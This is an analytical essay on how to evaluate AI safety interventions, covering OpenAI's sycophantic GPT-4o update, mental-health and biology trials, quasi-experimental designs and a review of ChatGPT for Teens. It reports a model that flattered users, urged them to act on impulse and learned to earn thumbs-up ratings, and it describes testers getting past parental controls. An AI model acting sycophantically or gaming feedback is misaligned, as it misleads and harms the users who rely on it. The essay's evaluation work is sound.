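In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had done well in live user tests but turned out to be harmful. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how this happened.

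In OpenAI's automated tests, the updated model's behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test (a comparison of two versions with live users), which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. The results suggested that users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable test results over the testers' impressions.

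The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI hasn't published the number of users in the A/B test, how long it ran or the size of the differences, so outsiders can't check its statistics. But more users would probably not have helped, because the test may well have measured users' preferences correctly. People often like replies that agree with them, so a test that counts user approval as success can't show that a model is pleasing people too much. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the live test was partly measuring how well the model had learned to earn a thumbs-up.

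*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have caught some of the damage, but a different outcome measure would have been quicker. OpenAI could have drawn conversations at random from both arms and asked raters, who didn't know which version they were reading, whether each reply endorsed something it should have questioned. If the share of such replies had risen from 5% to 15%, a sample of about 140 conversations from each arm would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A few people could score that many in a day or two.

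The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. A developer short of time should therefore test the combination that users will get, even if it has already tested each change separately.

OpenAI promised to treat problems like sycophancy as a reason to stop a release, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. That would have prevented this release. It could also block good ones, because OpenAI didn't report how often its testers sense a problem with an update that turns out to be fine. A sensible compromise would be to respond to such a warning by quickly measuring whatever worries the testers. OpenAI also said it might add an early phase for users who volunteer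 to give feedback. Volunteers could be good at spotting problems, but this phase would provide a randomised comparison only if chance decided which volunteers got the new version.

### What a trial with 160 people can show

Small trials can still be useful if the claim is narrow enough. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial of two versions of Woebot, an app that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers, who worked for Woebot's maker, randomly assigned 81 adults to a version in which an AI model generated some of the text and 79 to a version that followed fixed rules.

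The generative version had several guardrails. One classifier blocked messages from reaching the AI model if they suggested that users might hurt themselves or others. Another caught off-topic messages. The model's instructions prohibited it from diagnosing or giving medical advice, and a final check searched its replies for banned words. After the trial, two members of the team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules.

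The trial found no failures in 2,207 replies. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would put the upper 95% bound on the failure rate at about 0.14%, or one reply in 740. The replies came from at most 81 people, though, and the upper 95% bound on the share of users who would see a failure within two weeks is about 3.7%. So the trial is decent evidence that the guardrails work in most ordinary conversations, but it can't rule out a failure for one user in 30.

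The trial is even less informative about rare harm. It recorded no serious adverse events, but if the app seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would still be a 92% chance of seeing no serious harm in a group of 81. The trial also excluded the people for whom a failure would matter most, those with suicidal plans or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Campellone and colleagues acknowledged the trial's size, calling it exploratory and reporting descriptive figures without statistical tests.

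The definition of failure was narrow too. When one user wrote only that they were hungover, the app replied that drinking too much can mean having a good time and making memories. The team marked the reply as undesirable, but it counted as a pass because it broke none of the rules.

The comparison arm was well chosen because both groups used the same app and exercises, so the main difference between them was the generated text. In the generative group, 66% guessed their version correctly, compared with 34% in the other group. If everyone picked one of the two versions, about two thirds of each group thought they had the AI, so participants couldn't tell the versions apart.

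The trial took place in October 2023 with text-davinci-003, which predates GPT-4 and was already old when the results appeared. The guardrails might work just as well with a newer model, but someone would have to test that.

### When the model changes during the trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI helps beginners make viruses, a danger that safeguards are meant to prevent. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked in a biology laboratory on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

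The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025. GPT-5 came out on August 7, and the researchers gave it to the AI group for the last two weeks. They added Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. These additions kept the test closer to what a real beginner could use, but the result is an average over a changing set of models and can't show what GPT-5 alone would have done. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, almost 26 weeks after the last session. A leading model typically stays on top for about seven weeks, so the lead would have changed three or four times before publication.

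Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because tools and users' skills will improve. The trial also had too few successes to settle its main question. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and at the actual rate the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. But it found useful details that a benchmark would not have shown. People with AI got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, although the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Later trials can compare newer models against these findings.

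To keep AI away from the comparison arm, the researchers supplied the laptops and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasionally using AI for help, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. A company can't block other AI tools when its users are at home on their own phones. If it removes a risky feature for half of its teenage users, some of them will find the same feature in another chatbot.

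In a trial of AI coding tools, the main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without the tools, as the comparison required. METR (2026) had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, based on data from early 2025. It began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The programmers proposed the tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Many didn't want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

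The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. In the new estimates, AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers from the first trial (95% interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR believes the real speed-up is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large.

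METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or nothing. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more people might refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. In a trial of a safeguard, users would be more likely to drop out of the group that gets the safeguard than the group that doesn't, because a filter that blocks legitimate requests gives them a reason to leave.

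Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on such trials. The solutions they report include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems that track versions. Both make it quicker to repeat a trial on a new model.

A company testing a safeguard in its own product has the advantage of controlling model updates. If it has to update the model halfway through a trial, it can update both arms on the same day and compare them separately before and after the update. This keeps the comparison fair and shows whether the safeguard works on both versions. A holdout that lasts through three updates is better still. If the safeguard cuts harmful conversations by about one point on each of three models, there is good reason to expect a similar effect on the fourth.

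### Whether urgent decisions need a stricter threshold

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effect of AI, rather than the usual 0.05. This means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed less than once in 200 trials. The paper recommends the stricter threshold because the field is young, researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and early false results could mislead later researchers. It allows a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier studies and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. It also says that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

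At this threshold, the company would need about 9,000 conversations per arm instead of 5,300 to test its self-harm training. If conversations arrive at a steady rate, a four-week trial would take nearly seven weeks. If the company can't wait, its chance of detecting a real one-point fall drops from 80% to about 50%.

Suppose the industry tests 100 safeguards, of which ten work. With the usual 0.05 threshold and 80% power, eight of the ten will pass, along with about two that do nothing. With the same amount of data and a 0.005 threshold, only five of the working safeguards will pass, but almost none of the useless ones will. The stricter threshold therefore keeps out about two useless safeguards but also rejects three more that work. That makes it a poor choice for testing a cheap reminder that the company can remove at any time. It makes more sense for a safeguard that would halt legitimate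 work, or that would lead a company to release a dangerous model it would otherwise hold back.

The 0.005 threshold is therefore more suitable for published claims that others will rely on than for deciding whether to switch something on next week. A company can release a reminder after a result with a p-value of 0.04, describe the evidence as suggestive, and keep a holdout running until the evidence is stronger. The guidelines allow this because they treat p-values as degrees of evidence rather than a pass mark.

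*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes much further, arguing that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of how AI helps people in a laboratory. It recommends describing in rich detail how people use the tools, on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this some support, because its chat logs and step-by-step records were more informative than its main result. But a company about to release a safeguard does need a yes-or-no answer, and it can't tell from description alone whether a fall from 4% to 3% was luck.

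## Assessing an intervention without randomisation

Sometimes evaluators can't randomise who gets an intervention. A law may require a feature on every account from the same day, or a company may switch it on for everyone before anyone thinks of measuring its effect. Outsiders who test another firm's product usually have no say in which users get which version. Evaluators can still estimate an effect in these cases, but they have to assume something about what would have happened without the intervention, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

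Suppose the invented company launches a teen mode on all its teenage accounts at once. One aim is to steer teenagers who mention self-harm towards help, so the company measures crisis referrals, the share of conversations mentioning self-harm in which the chatbot names a helpline or a professional.

### Before and after

The chatbot makes a referral in 60% of these conversations in the week before the launch and in 72% in the fourth week after it. A before-and-after comparison means attributing the whole 12-point rise to the teen mode, which is right only if the rate would otherwise have stayed at 60%.

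If an outcome changes after an intervention launches, many other things could have caused the change. The company may have updated the model in the same month, or the school year may have started, which changes who is chatting and what they chat about. Companies also often act after an unusually bad week, and the next weeks tend to be more ordinary whatever anyone does (regression to the mean), so an intervention can appear to work even when it has no effect.

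The company can check the assumption by listing everything else it changed between the two weeks, and by looking at an outcome the teen mode shouldn't affect. If the chatbot also began sending more people with sprained ankles to a doctor, something broader than the teen mode has changed. If neither check finds a problem, the assumption is more believable, but there could still be a cause that nobody thought of.

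### Continuing the old trend

The company has older conversations on file and can score them in a day or two. It finds that the referral rate was already rising before the launch, from 55% to 60% over six weeks, or one point a week. If that trend had continued, the rate would have reached 64% by the fourth week after the launch, so the estimated effect of the teen mode is eight points instead of 12.

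This design is called an interrupted time series. In its simplest form, the researcher fits:

Rate = a + b × week + c × after

Here, a is the starting level, b is the weekly trend, and "after" is 0 before the launch and 1 afterwards, so c is the jump at the launch. A fuller version also lets the trend change then, which suits an intervention that takes effect slowly or wears off.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time as the launch. One check is to pretend that the launch took place a few weeks earlier and fit the same model to data from before the real launch. A large "effect" at this false date shows that the rate fluctuates for other reasons.

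A projection from a short history is imprecise. If the weekly rates scatter by about one point around the line, a forecast four weeks ahead has a margin of roughly five points either way with six weeks of data, and about three with twelve. Extending the history only requires scoring older records, so a company in a hurry should go back as far as its records are comparable.

### Comparing two changes

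If a company releases a new model in the same week it launches a teen mode, the trend among teen accounts will reflect both changes. Adult accounts get the new model but not the teen mode, so comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of the teen mode from that of the model.

| | Teen accounts | Adult accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Week before launch | 60% | 58% |
| Fourth week after launch | 72% | 66% |
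| Rise | 12 points | 8 points |

Subtracting one rise from the other gives a difference-in-differences estimate:

(72 − 60) − (66 − 58) = 4 points

The eight-point change among adults combines the old upward trend with the effect of the new model. If these affected teenagers as much as adults, only four of the original 12 points came from the teen mode.

The assumption is that, without the teen mode, the two rates would have risen by the same number of points, even if they started at different levels. The company can check whether the gap between teenagers and adults held steady in earlier weeks. A steady gap would support the assumption, but something that affects only teenagers, such as the start of term, could still happen in the launch week. The company should also check whether any adult accounts got the teen mode, for instance because the software mistook some adults for teenagers.

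The estimated effect sometimes depends on whether, without the intervention, the two groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points or by the same proportion. Suppose harmful replies fall from 20% to 12% for teenagers, who have the teen mode, and from 10% to 5% for adults, who don't. If both rates would have fallen by the same number of points, the teen mode reduced harmful replies by three points. But the adult rate halved, and if the teenage rate would also have halved, to 10%, the teen mode made things two points worse. This problem is small when the groups start at similar rates, such as 60% and 58%.

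The better design also gives a less precise result. With 500 conversations behind each of the four percentages in the table, the 95% interval for the teen mode's effect is about −4 to 12 points. The naive comparison of teenagers before and after has an interval of 6 to 18 points, which looks more convincing but is centred on the wrong number. The company would need about 4,500 conversations behind each percentage to detect a four-point effect reliably.

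### Accounts on either side of a cut-off

Now suppose the company doesn't know everyone's age. Its software gives each account a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the user is to be under 18, and any account scoring 50 or more goes into the teen mode. A user who scores 51 is probably much like one who scores 49, but only the user who scores 51 gets the teen mode. Comparing accounts just above and just below the cutoff is called a regression discontinuity design.

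The company fits one line to the accounts below 50 and another to those above, then measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If the lower line reaches 67% at that point and the upper one starts at 71%, the estimated effect is four percentage points. The company shouldn't simply compare the averages on each side, because users with higher scores are younger and may get more referrals anyway.

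This is usually the most convincing of the four designs, because the company knows exactly what decided who got the mode. The design assumes that nothing else changes at a score of 50 and that users can't choose which side of it they fall on. If teenagers have learned to write like adults to escape the mode, the company will probably find an unusually large number of accounts just below the cut-off. It can also compare accounts on the two sides using measures that the mode can't have affected, such as account age or the referral rate a month before launch, and check for jumps in the outcome at scores of 40 and 60, where the mode doesn't change.

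The result applies only to users near the cut-off, whose age is hard for the software to estimate. It may not hold for a 13-year-old with a score of 98. The method also needs a lot of data. Detecting a four-point difference takes about 2,100 conversations on each side of the cut-off in a simple comparison, and about four times as many once the company fits the two lines.

OpenAI could try this on its own product, because the age estimate described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) decides which version some accounts get. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version can leave it by verifying their age. OpenAI would still have to count them on the side where their score placed them, for the same reason that a trial counts people who switch a reminder off. Outsiders don't have the scores, so they have to use other designs.

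### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

The Youth AI Safety Institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media and technology for families. The Institute was already testing ChatGPT in the summer of 2026, so it had a baseline when OpenAI launched the teenage version on August 18. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* came out on October 7, seven weeks after the launch. It rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

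Testers posing as teenagers sent the same prompts before and after the launch, from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent's account. They ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28. The mental-health part had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service.

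| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies to these 201 prompts that contained a question, often a safety check such as whether the teenager felt faint, also fell from nearly all before the launch to 13% afterwards. Replies became about half as long but harder to read, going from an eighth-grade to roughly a tenth-grade reading level. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the new content sound, and in some areas better than before. In one eating-disorder conversation, ChatGPT refused to give a minimum calorie number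 and recognised the signs of physical danger. It refused explicit sexual roleplay both before and after the launch.

The design has several strengths. Reeves, Deeks and colleagues (2024), in *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects*, advise people who review medical studies to pay more attention to a study's features, such as which parts the researchers planned in advance, than to its design label. Here the psychiatrists had chosen the 201 prompts beforehand, so nobody could drop awkward ones later. On launch day, Torney and Radesky also published the Institute's questions, including how long alerts take and how often they fail, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. This is looser than pre-registration because it doesn't specify an effect size or an analysis. Because the testers sent fixed prompts, a change in the kind of teenager using ChatGPT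 can't explain the results.

The overall figures combine large changes in opposite directions. Hotline mentions fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts, from 64% to 32% on psychosis and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm. They rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. A set with more prompts about substance use and fewer about depression could have shown an overall improvement. The 95% interval for the overall ten-point fall in hotline mentions is about 1 to 19 points, ignoring the pairing and the similarity of prompts within a topic. The three-point fall in replies with any resource could easily be due to chance.

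Establishing the cause is harder. The Institute points out that its two windows came one after the other, so it can't separate the effect of the new mode from that of any change in the underlying model between July and late September. OpenAI changed the model at least once in that period, giving paying users a revised version on August 6, inside the first window. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the revised model as tuned for more focused answers with less unneeded detail, and says that it encourages teenagers who need support to connect with people they trust.

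Those are two of the changes that the Institute found. Shorter replies may also explain much of the fall in resources. The first three rows of the table add up to about 1.5 kinds of resource per reply before and 1.2 after, while the share of replies with at least one hardly changed. A model that had stopped listing several options at once would produce this pattern. Before the launch, the Institute tested on paid accounts and did much of that testing in July, so many of its "before" replies probably came from the older model. The teen mode may still have contributed, but the before-and-after figures can't show how much.

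The Institute also says it didn't calculate how closely its scorers agreed. This matters little for checking whether a reply names a hotline, since two people will seldom disagree about that, but it matters more for clinical quality, which psychiatrists can judge very differently even with a shared rubric.

### Findings that need no comparison arm

Many of the Institute's conclusions don't depend on what ChatGPT was like in July, because one successful bypass is enough to show that a control can be evaded, whether it is a parental setting or a sandbox. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers. The testers found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the tag "@study" from a message, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. They also got around Quiet Hours, which are supposed to shut the app, by changing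 the device's time zone.

OpenAI disputes the importance of the Study Hours result more than the result itself. The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning* reported that the company had designed the feature to be flexible, after expert guidance and input from teenagers. More testing wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the feature should do.

The age-prediction test was also informative without a baseline. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds, then wrote about middle school, puberty and locker combinations, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users* reports a total of 982 prompts over a week. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved an account into the teen version. The system can therefore miss a very obvious case for a week, but the test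 doesn't show what share of real teenagers the system misses, because the testers used only a few accounts and a real account has months of history.

The level of crisis referrals after launch can also be judged on its own. Of the 201 prompts that needed a crisis resource, 74% got one, which is far below the Institute's bar of 95% success on the most severe harms, even allowing for chance. But a chatbot that referred everyone to a hotline would clear that bar, so the Institute was right to also look at prompts that didn't need a referral. ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about attention disorders that the experts had judged not to need one.

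The claim that some protections "got worse with the new Teen mode" does need a comparison. It is true if "with" only means "after", but a reader could easily think the mode caused the decline. The level of protection in September matters more than the cause to a parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT, but OpenAI needs to know the cause to decide whether to change the teen mode or the model underneath it.

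OpenAI's own evidence also lacks a comparison. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reported OpenAI's figure that in nearly half of teenage conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Some of those conversations would have ended anyway. The Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages, and a teenager who has been typing for an hour and a half may well be about to stop. OpenAI would need to know how often similar conversations end within five minutes without a reminder.

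The company also said that its aggregate data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period studied. This can be true alongside the Institute's result, because the number of hotlines shown will rise if enough additional teenagers use ChatGPT or mention a crisis, even if each such message is less likely to get one. The rate could also have risen in real use while falling on the Institute's prompts if many real conversations are about drugs, where hotline mentions increased.

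### The alerts that did not arrive

The Institute's most alarming finding was that no parent account in its test received an alert. Testers created more than a dozen free accounts for four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one injuring herself and two with eating disorders, and linked each to a parent account before starting. Their conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures.

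When the Institute sent OpenAI a draft, the company replied that the test was flawed because accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The testers had no obvious way of knowing this. OpenAI's help article *Parental controls in ChatGPT* mentioned no waiting period at the start of August, though a later version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, says there may be a wait of "up to a few hours". OpenAI told the press that most of the testing might have finished before activation was complete (Los Angeles Times, *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026), and that a technical issue might have delayed messages (Engadget, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

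The Institute went back to its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more. In a statement reported in KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, said the conclusion stood because several accounts had passed the activation period and still produced no alerts.

How much this result shows depends on how many accounts "several" means. If three accounts were properly active and none produced an alert, the upper 95% bound on how often alerts work is 63%. It would be 39% with six accounts and 22% with 12. The real uncertainty is larger, because the accounts shared four scripts. The eating-disorder alerts went live only on September 10, so eating-disorder conversations before that date couldn't have triggered one.

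One part of the finding doesn't depend on the count. A parent who links accounts because a child is in trouble that evening may get no alert for the first few hours, and the help page didn't warn parents of this until the Institute's review. That is a fault in the product or its instructions, even if the alerts work perfectly afterwards.

The Institute's explanation has weaker support. The Institute received four alerts, all on accounts it had used for weeks to test hundreds of prompts, and concluded that alerts appear to depend more on an account's history than on a message's severity. But those accounts had also been linked for weeks, so the waiting period would explain part of the pattern. Human review is another possible explanation. Trained staff check self-harm and eating-disorder concerns before OpenAI alerts a parent, and they may have doubted some of the scripts, such as one in which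 a girl asks how to cut herself more deeply and then claims to be asking about cooking.

A short follow-up could separate these explanations. The Institute could link 60 new accounts, wait a full day, fill half of them with a few weeks of ordinary homework questions and leave the rest empty, then run the same crisis scripts on all of them. If none of the 30 empty accounts produced an alert, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the alert rate near 10%, and the activation period could not explain the result. If the accounts with only homework history also produced no alerts, the length of an account's history alone would not be enough to trigger one. OpenAI could also send a harmless test alert to every parent account first, to confirm that the connection works.

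The alert times were encouraging, but four alerts from two accounts were too few to say whether alerts had improved. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first crisis message and another arrived three days after it. After the launch, two arrived on a different account, each within an hour of testing on that topic.

### What the rollout and adult accounts could have added

OpenAI switched the teen features on gradually, and the Institute made sure that its accounts had them before it began the second round. It could have used the rollout to compare replies with and without the mode. If it had created a batch of identical teenage accounts before August 18, some would probably have received the mode earlier than others. It could then have sent the 201 prompts to both groups on the same day, while all of the accounts used the August 6 model. The rollout order might not have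 been random, but accounts that the same testers set up in the same way should differ little. The testers would have had to send the prompts before every account received the mode.

Adult accounts could also have served as a comparison. The Institute reports using 19-year-old accounts only after the launch, to test age prediction. Running the 201 prompts on such an account in July and again in September would have added about 400 prompts, a tenth of the total. If hotline mentions had fallen by ten points on that account too, the teen mode would probably not have been the cause. ChatGPT never moved the 19-year-old accounts into the teen version during the age-prediction test, which suggests that the comparison account would have stayed on the adult version.

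Subtracting the adults' change would still not have isolated the effect of the teen mode, because the August model also came with training aimed specifically at users under 18. Only the rollout comparison could have separated the effect of that training from the effect of the teen mode.

The Institute may also be able to use data it already has. If it ran enough prompts between August 6 and August 17, it can sort its "before" replies by date and see whether hotline mentions had already dropped by then, since the launch couldn't have caused a drop that came before it.

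### How far non-randomised estimates miss

Researchers can test these methods by estimating a randomised trial's effect without using its control group, then comparing the estimate with the trial's result. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, did this with 663 advertising experiments on Facebook. In each experiment, Facebook had withheld an ad from a random group of users, which gave the researchers a reliable estimate of the ad's effect. They then ignored that group and compared people who had seen the ad with people who could have seen it but hadn't.

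They had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user, such as age, interests and past purchases, to make the two groups comparable. One method, matching, estimated each user's chance of seeing the ad and compared users with similar chances. The other, double machine learning, also predicted each user's behaviour and used both predictions to correct the estimate of the ad's effect. The table gives the median lift, which is the percentage by which the ad increased an action among those who saw it.

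| Action | Randomised | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final step, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Even the better method put the typical effect on the final step at nearly five times its actual size. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistics. Facebook chooses who sees an ad through an auction that considers how likely each person is to respond, and it doesn't keep everything that went into each auction. The people who saw the ad were therefore already more likely to buy, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully reconstruct. The methods did somewhat better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before.

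Evidence from medicine is more reassuring. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane, found smaller differences on average between randomised and non-randomised results. According to its summary, *Comparing effect estimates of randomized controlled trials and observational studies*, the review gathered earlier reviews that had compared the two kinds of study. The non-randomised studies included some that follow groups of patients over time and some that look back at people who have already fallen ill.

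Part of the contrast probably comes from how people come to receive the intervention. Doctors choose treatments for reasons that are often recorded in the patient's notes, so researchers can adjust for them. Facebook's auction is built to show ads to the people most likely to act on them, and much of the data it uses is not kept, so researchers cannot adjust for it later.

Bias also matters less when the effect is large. If people who see an ad would have bought 18% more than the others anyway, a true lift of 5% looks like 24% (1.18 × 1.05 = 1.24). If the ad had doubled purchases, the same bias would turn a lift of 100% into 136%, which overstates the effect but doesn't mislead about whether the ad works. Similarly, a study can show that a medical treatment with a large effect works despite a bias that would obscure the effect of an ad.

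Averaging also makes the medical studies look more accurate than they are. If half of them overstate an effect by 20% and half understate it by 20%, the average error is zero, though every study is wrong. A small average difference in medicine therefore doesn't guarantee that any one study is accurate. In advertising, the errors are mostly in the same direction, because the platform keeps showing ads to likely buyers.

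Some safety features select people much as Facebook's auction does. Parental alerts go to the families of the teenagers who seem to be in most danger, so comparing those teenagers with others would make alerts look harmful even if they save lives. Adjusting for age and hours of use wouldn't fix that, because the classifier and the reviewers chose whom to alert based on the messages themselves. An age-based teen mode has a milder version of the problem, because age is a simpler rule than a prediction of who will respond. Tests with scripted prompts avoid it entirely, because testers send every prompt to both versions, but anything else that changed between the two dates could still affect the results.

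## Choosing a design when there is a deadline

Suppose the invented company is about to launch parental alerts and has a month to find out whether they help. It could test the classifier on scripted conversations, draw lots among families, or switch the alerts on for everyone and compare the weeks before and after. Five questions help it choose:

1. How severe is the harm, and how often does it happen?
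2. Can the company withdraw the intervention?
3. Could the intervention itself do harm?
4. Can chance decide who gets it?
5. How soon will the answer go out of date?

The more severe the harm, the less evidence the company should wait for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early precautions are more likely to backfire because they rest on limited evidence, but waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable when the harm is severe. Developers can put off addressing some distant risks, because it is much easier to design a safeguard once they know how the dangerous capability arises, but a company with teenage users in crisis this week can't wait.

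Whether a trial can finish in time depends on how often the harm occurs. Detecting a halving of the harm rate takes about 70 harms in total. If 1,000 harms a week occur without the intervention, a trial will collect 70 within a day, but at two a week it will need about 11 months.

The company can switch off the alert feature in minutes, but it can't take back an alert that a parent has already read. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model once the public has downloaded it. If a mistake would be permanent, the company should test more before release and start with a smaller group.

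An alert could get a teenager help, but it could also reveal to a violent parent something the teenager needed to keep private. A simple bug fix has no comparable risk, so a trial would mostly delay it.

Researchers can randomly assign which families get alerts, unless a law requires alerts for everyone. Even when random assignment is possible, the trial may answer the wrong question. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that researchers typically ask one person to quit social media while her friends keep using it, whereas critics of social media care about what would happen if everyone changed. To study that, researchers would have to randomly assign whole schools or towns.

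The last question matters because the top AI model is typically overtaken after only about seven weeks. A result about how one version words its replies may not hold for the next. Whether parents read alerts at 2 a.m. depends little on the model, so a result about that will probably last longer.

| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| The intervention almost certainly works and can hardly do harm | Release it to everyone now and check that it functions |
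| It might backfire, the company can withdraw it, and harms are common | Release it to a random half for a few weeks, with a fixed date for the decision |
| Nobody could undo a mistake | Test it on prompts and with attackers, then release it to a small random group |
| The harm is severe but too rare to count | Release it on the best evidence available, attack it to find flaws, and randomise only its details |
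| Chance can't decide who gets it | Record a baseline now, stagger the start if possible, and set a review date |
| The answer will expire within weeks | Run a paired prompt test in days and keep a holdout through model updates |

### What hurrying and waiting cost

A rough calculation can show whether a trial is worth the delay. Suppose 1,000 harms occur each week without the intervention. The company thinks there is a 60% chance that the intervention will halve them, to 500, and a 40% chance that it will raise them by a fifth, to 1,200. It wants to minimize harms over the next 52 weeks.

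If it releases the intervention to everyone and never checks, the expected number of harms is:

52 × (0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,200) = 52 × 780 = 40,560

It could instead release the intervention to a random half of users for four weeks, then give it to everyone if it works and to nobody if it doesn't:

4 × (½ × 780 + ½ × 1,000) + 48 × (0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 3,560 + 33,600 = 37,160

Or it could withhold the intervention during 26 weeks of study and then act on the answer:

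26 × 1,000 + 26 × 700 = 44,200

The four-week trial leads to the fewest total harms, 3,400 fewer than unchecked release and 7,040 fewer than the long study. It does better than unchecked release because, in the 40% of cases where the intervention backfires, the company finds out and stops.

A more confident company has less to gain from a trial. If p is the probability that the intervention works, immediate, unchecked full release leads to 62,400 − 36,400p expected harms and the trial leads to 52,400 − 25,400p. The two are equal when p is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%, and above that immediate release leads to fewer expected harms. The trial leads to fewer expected harms than never releasing the intervention as long as p is above about 2%.

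The answers to the five questions can change which option wins.

| Version of the example | Release to everyone, never check | Random half for four weeks, then act |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40,560 | 37,160 |
| At worst, the intervention does nothing | 36,400 | 37,000 |
| Users who have received it can't lose it | 40,560 | 39,080 |
| A new model makes the answer useless after seven weeks | 5,460 | 5,660 |

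Full release is the better choice when the intervention can't backfire, because a trial then only delays a possible benefit. It is also better over a seven-week period, because the trial takes up more than half of the time in which its result would be useful. Shortening that trial to two weeks would cut its total to 5,280 and make the trial the better choice again.

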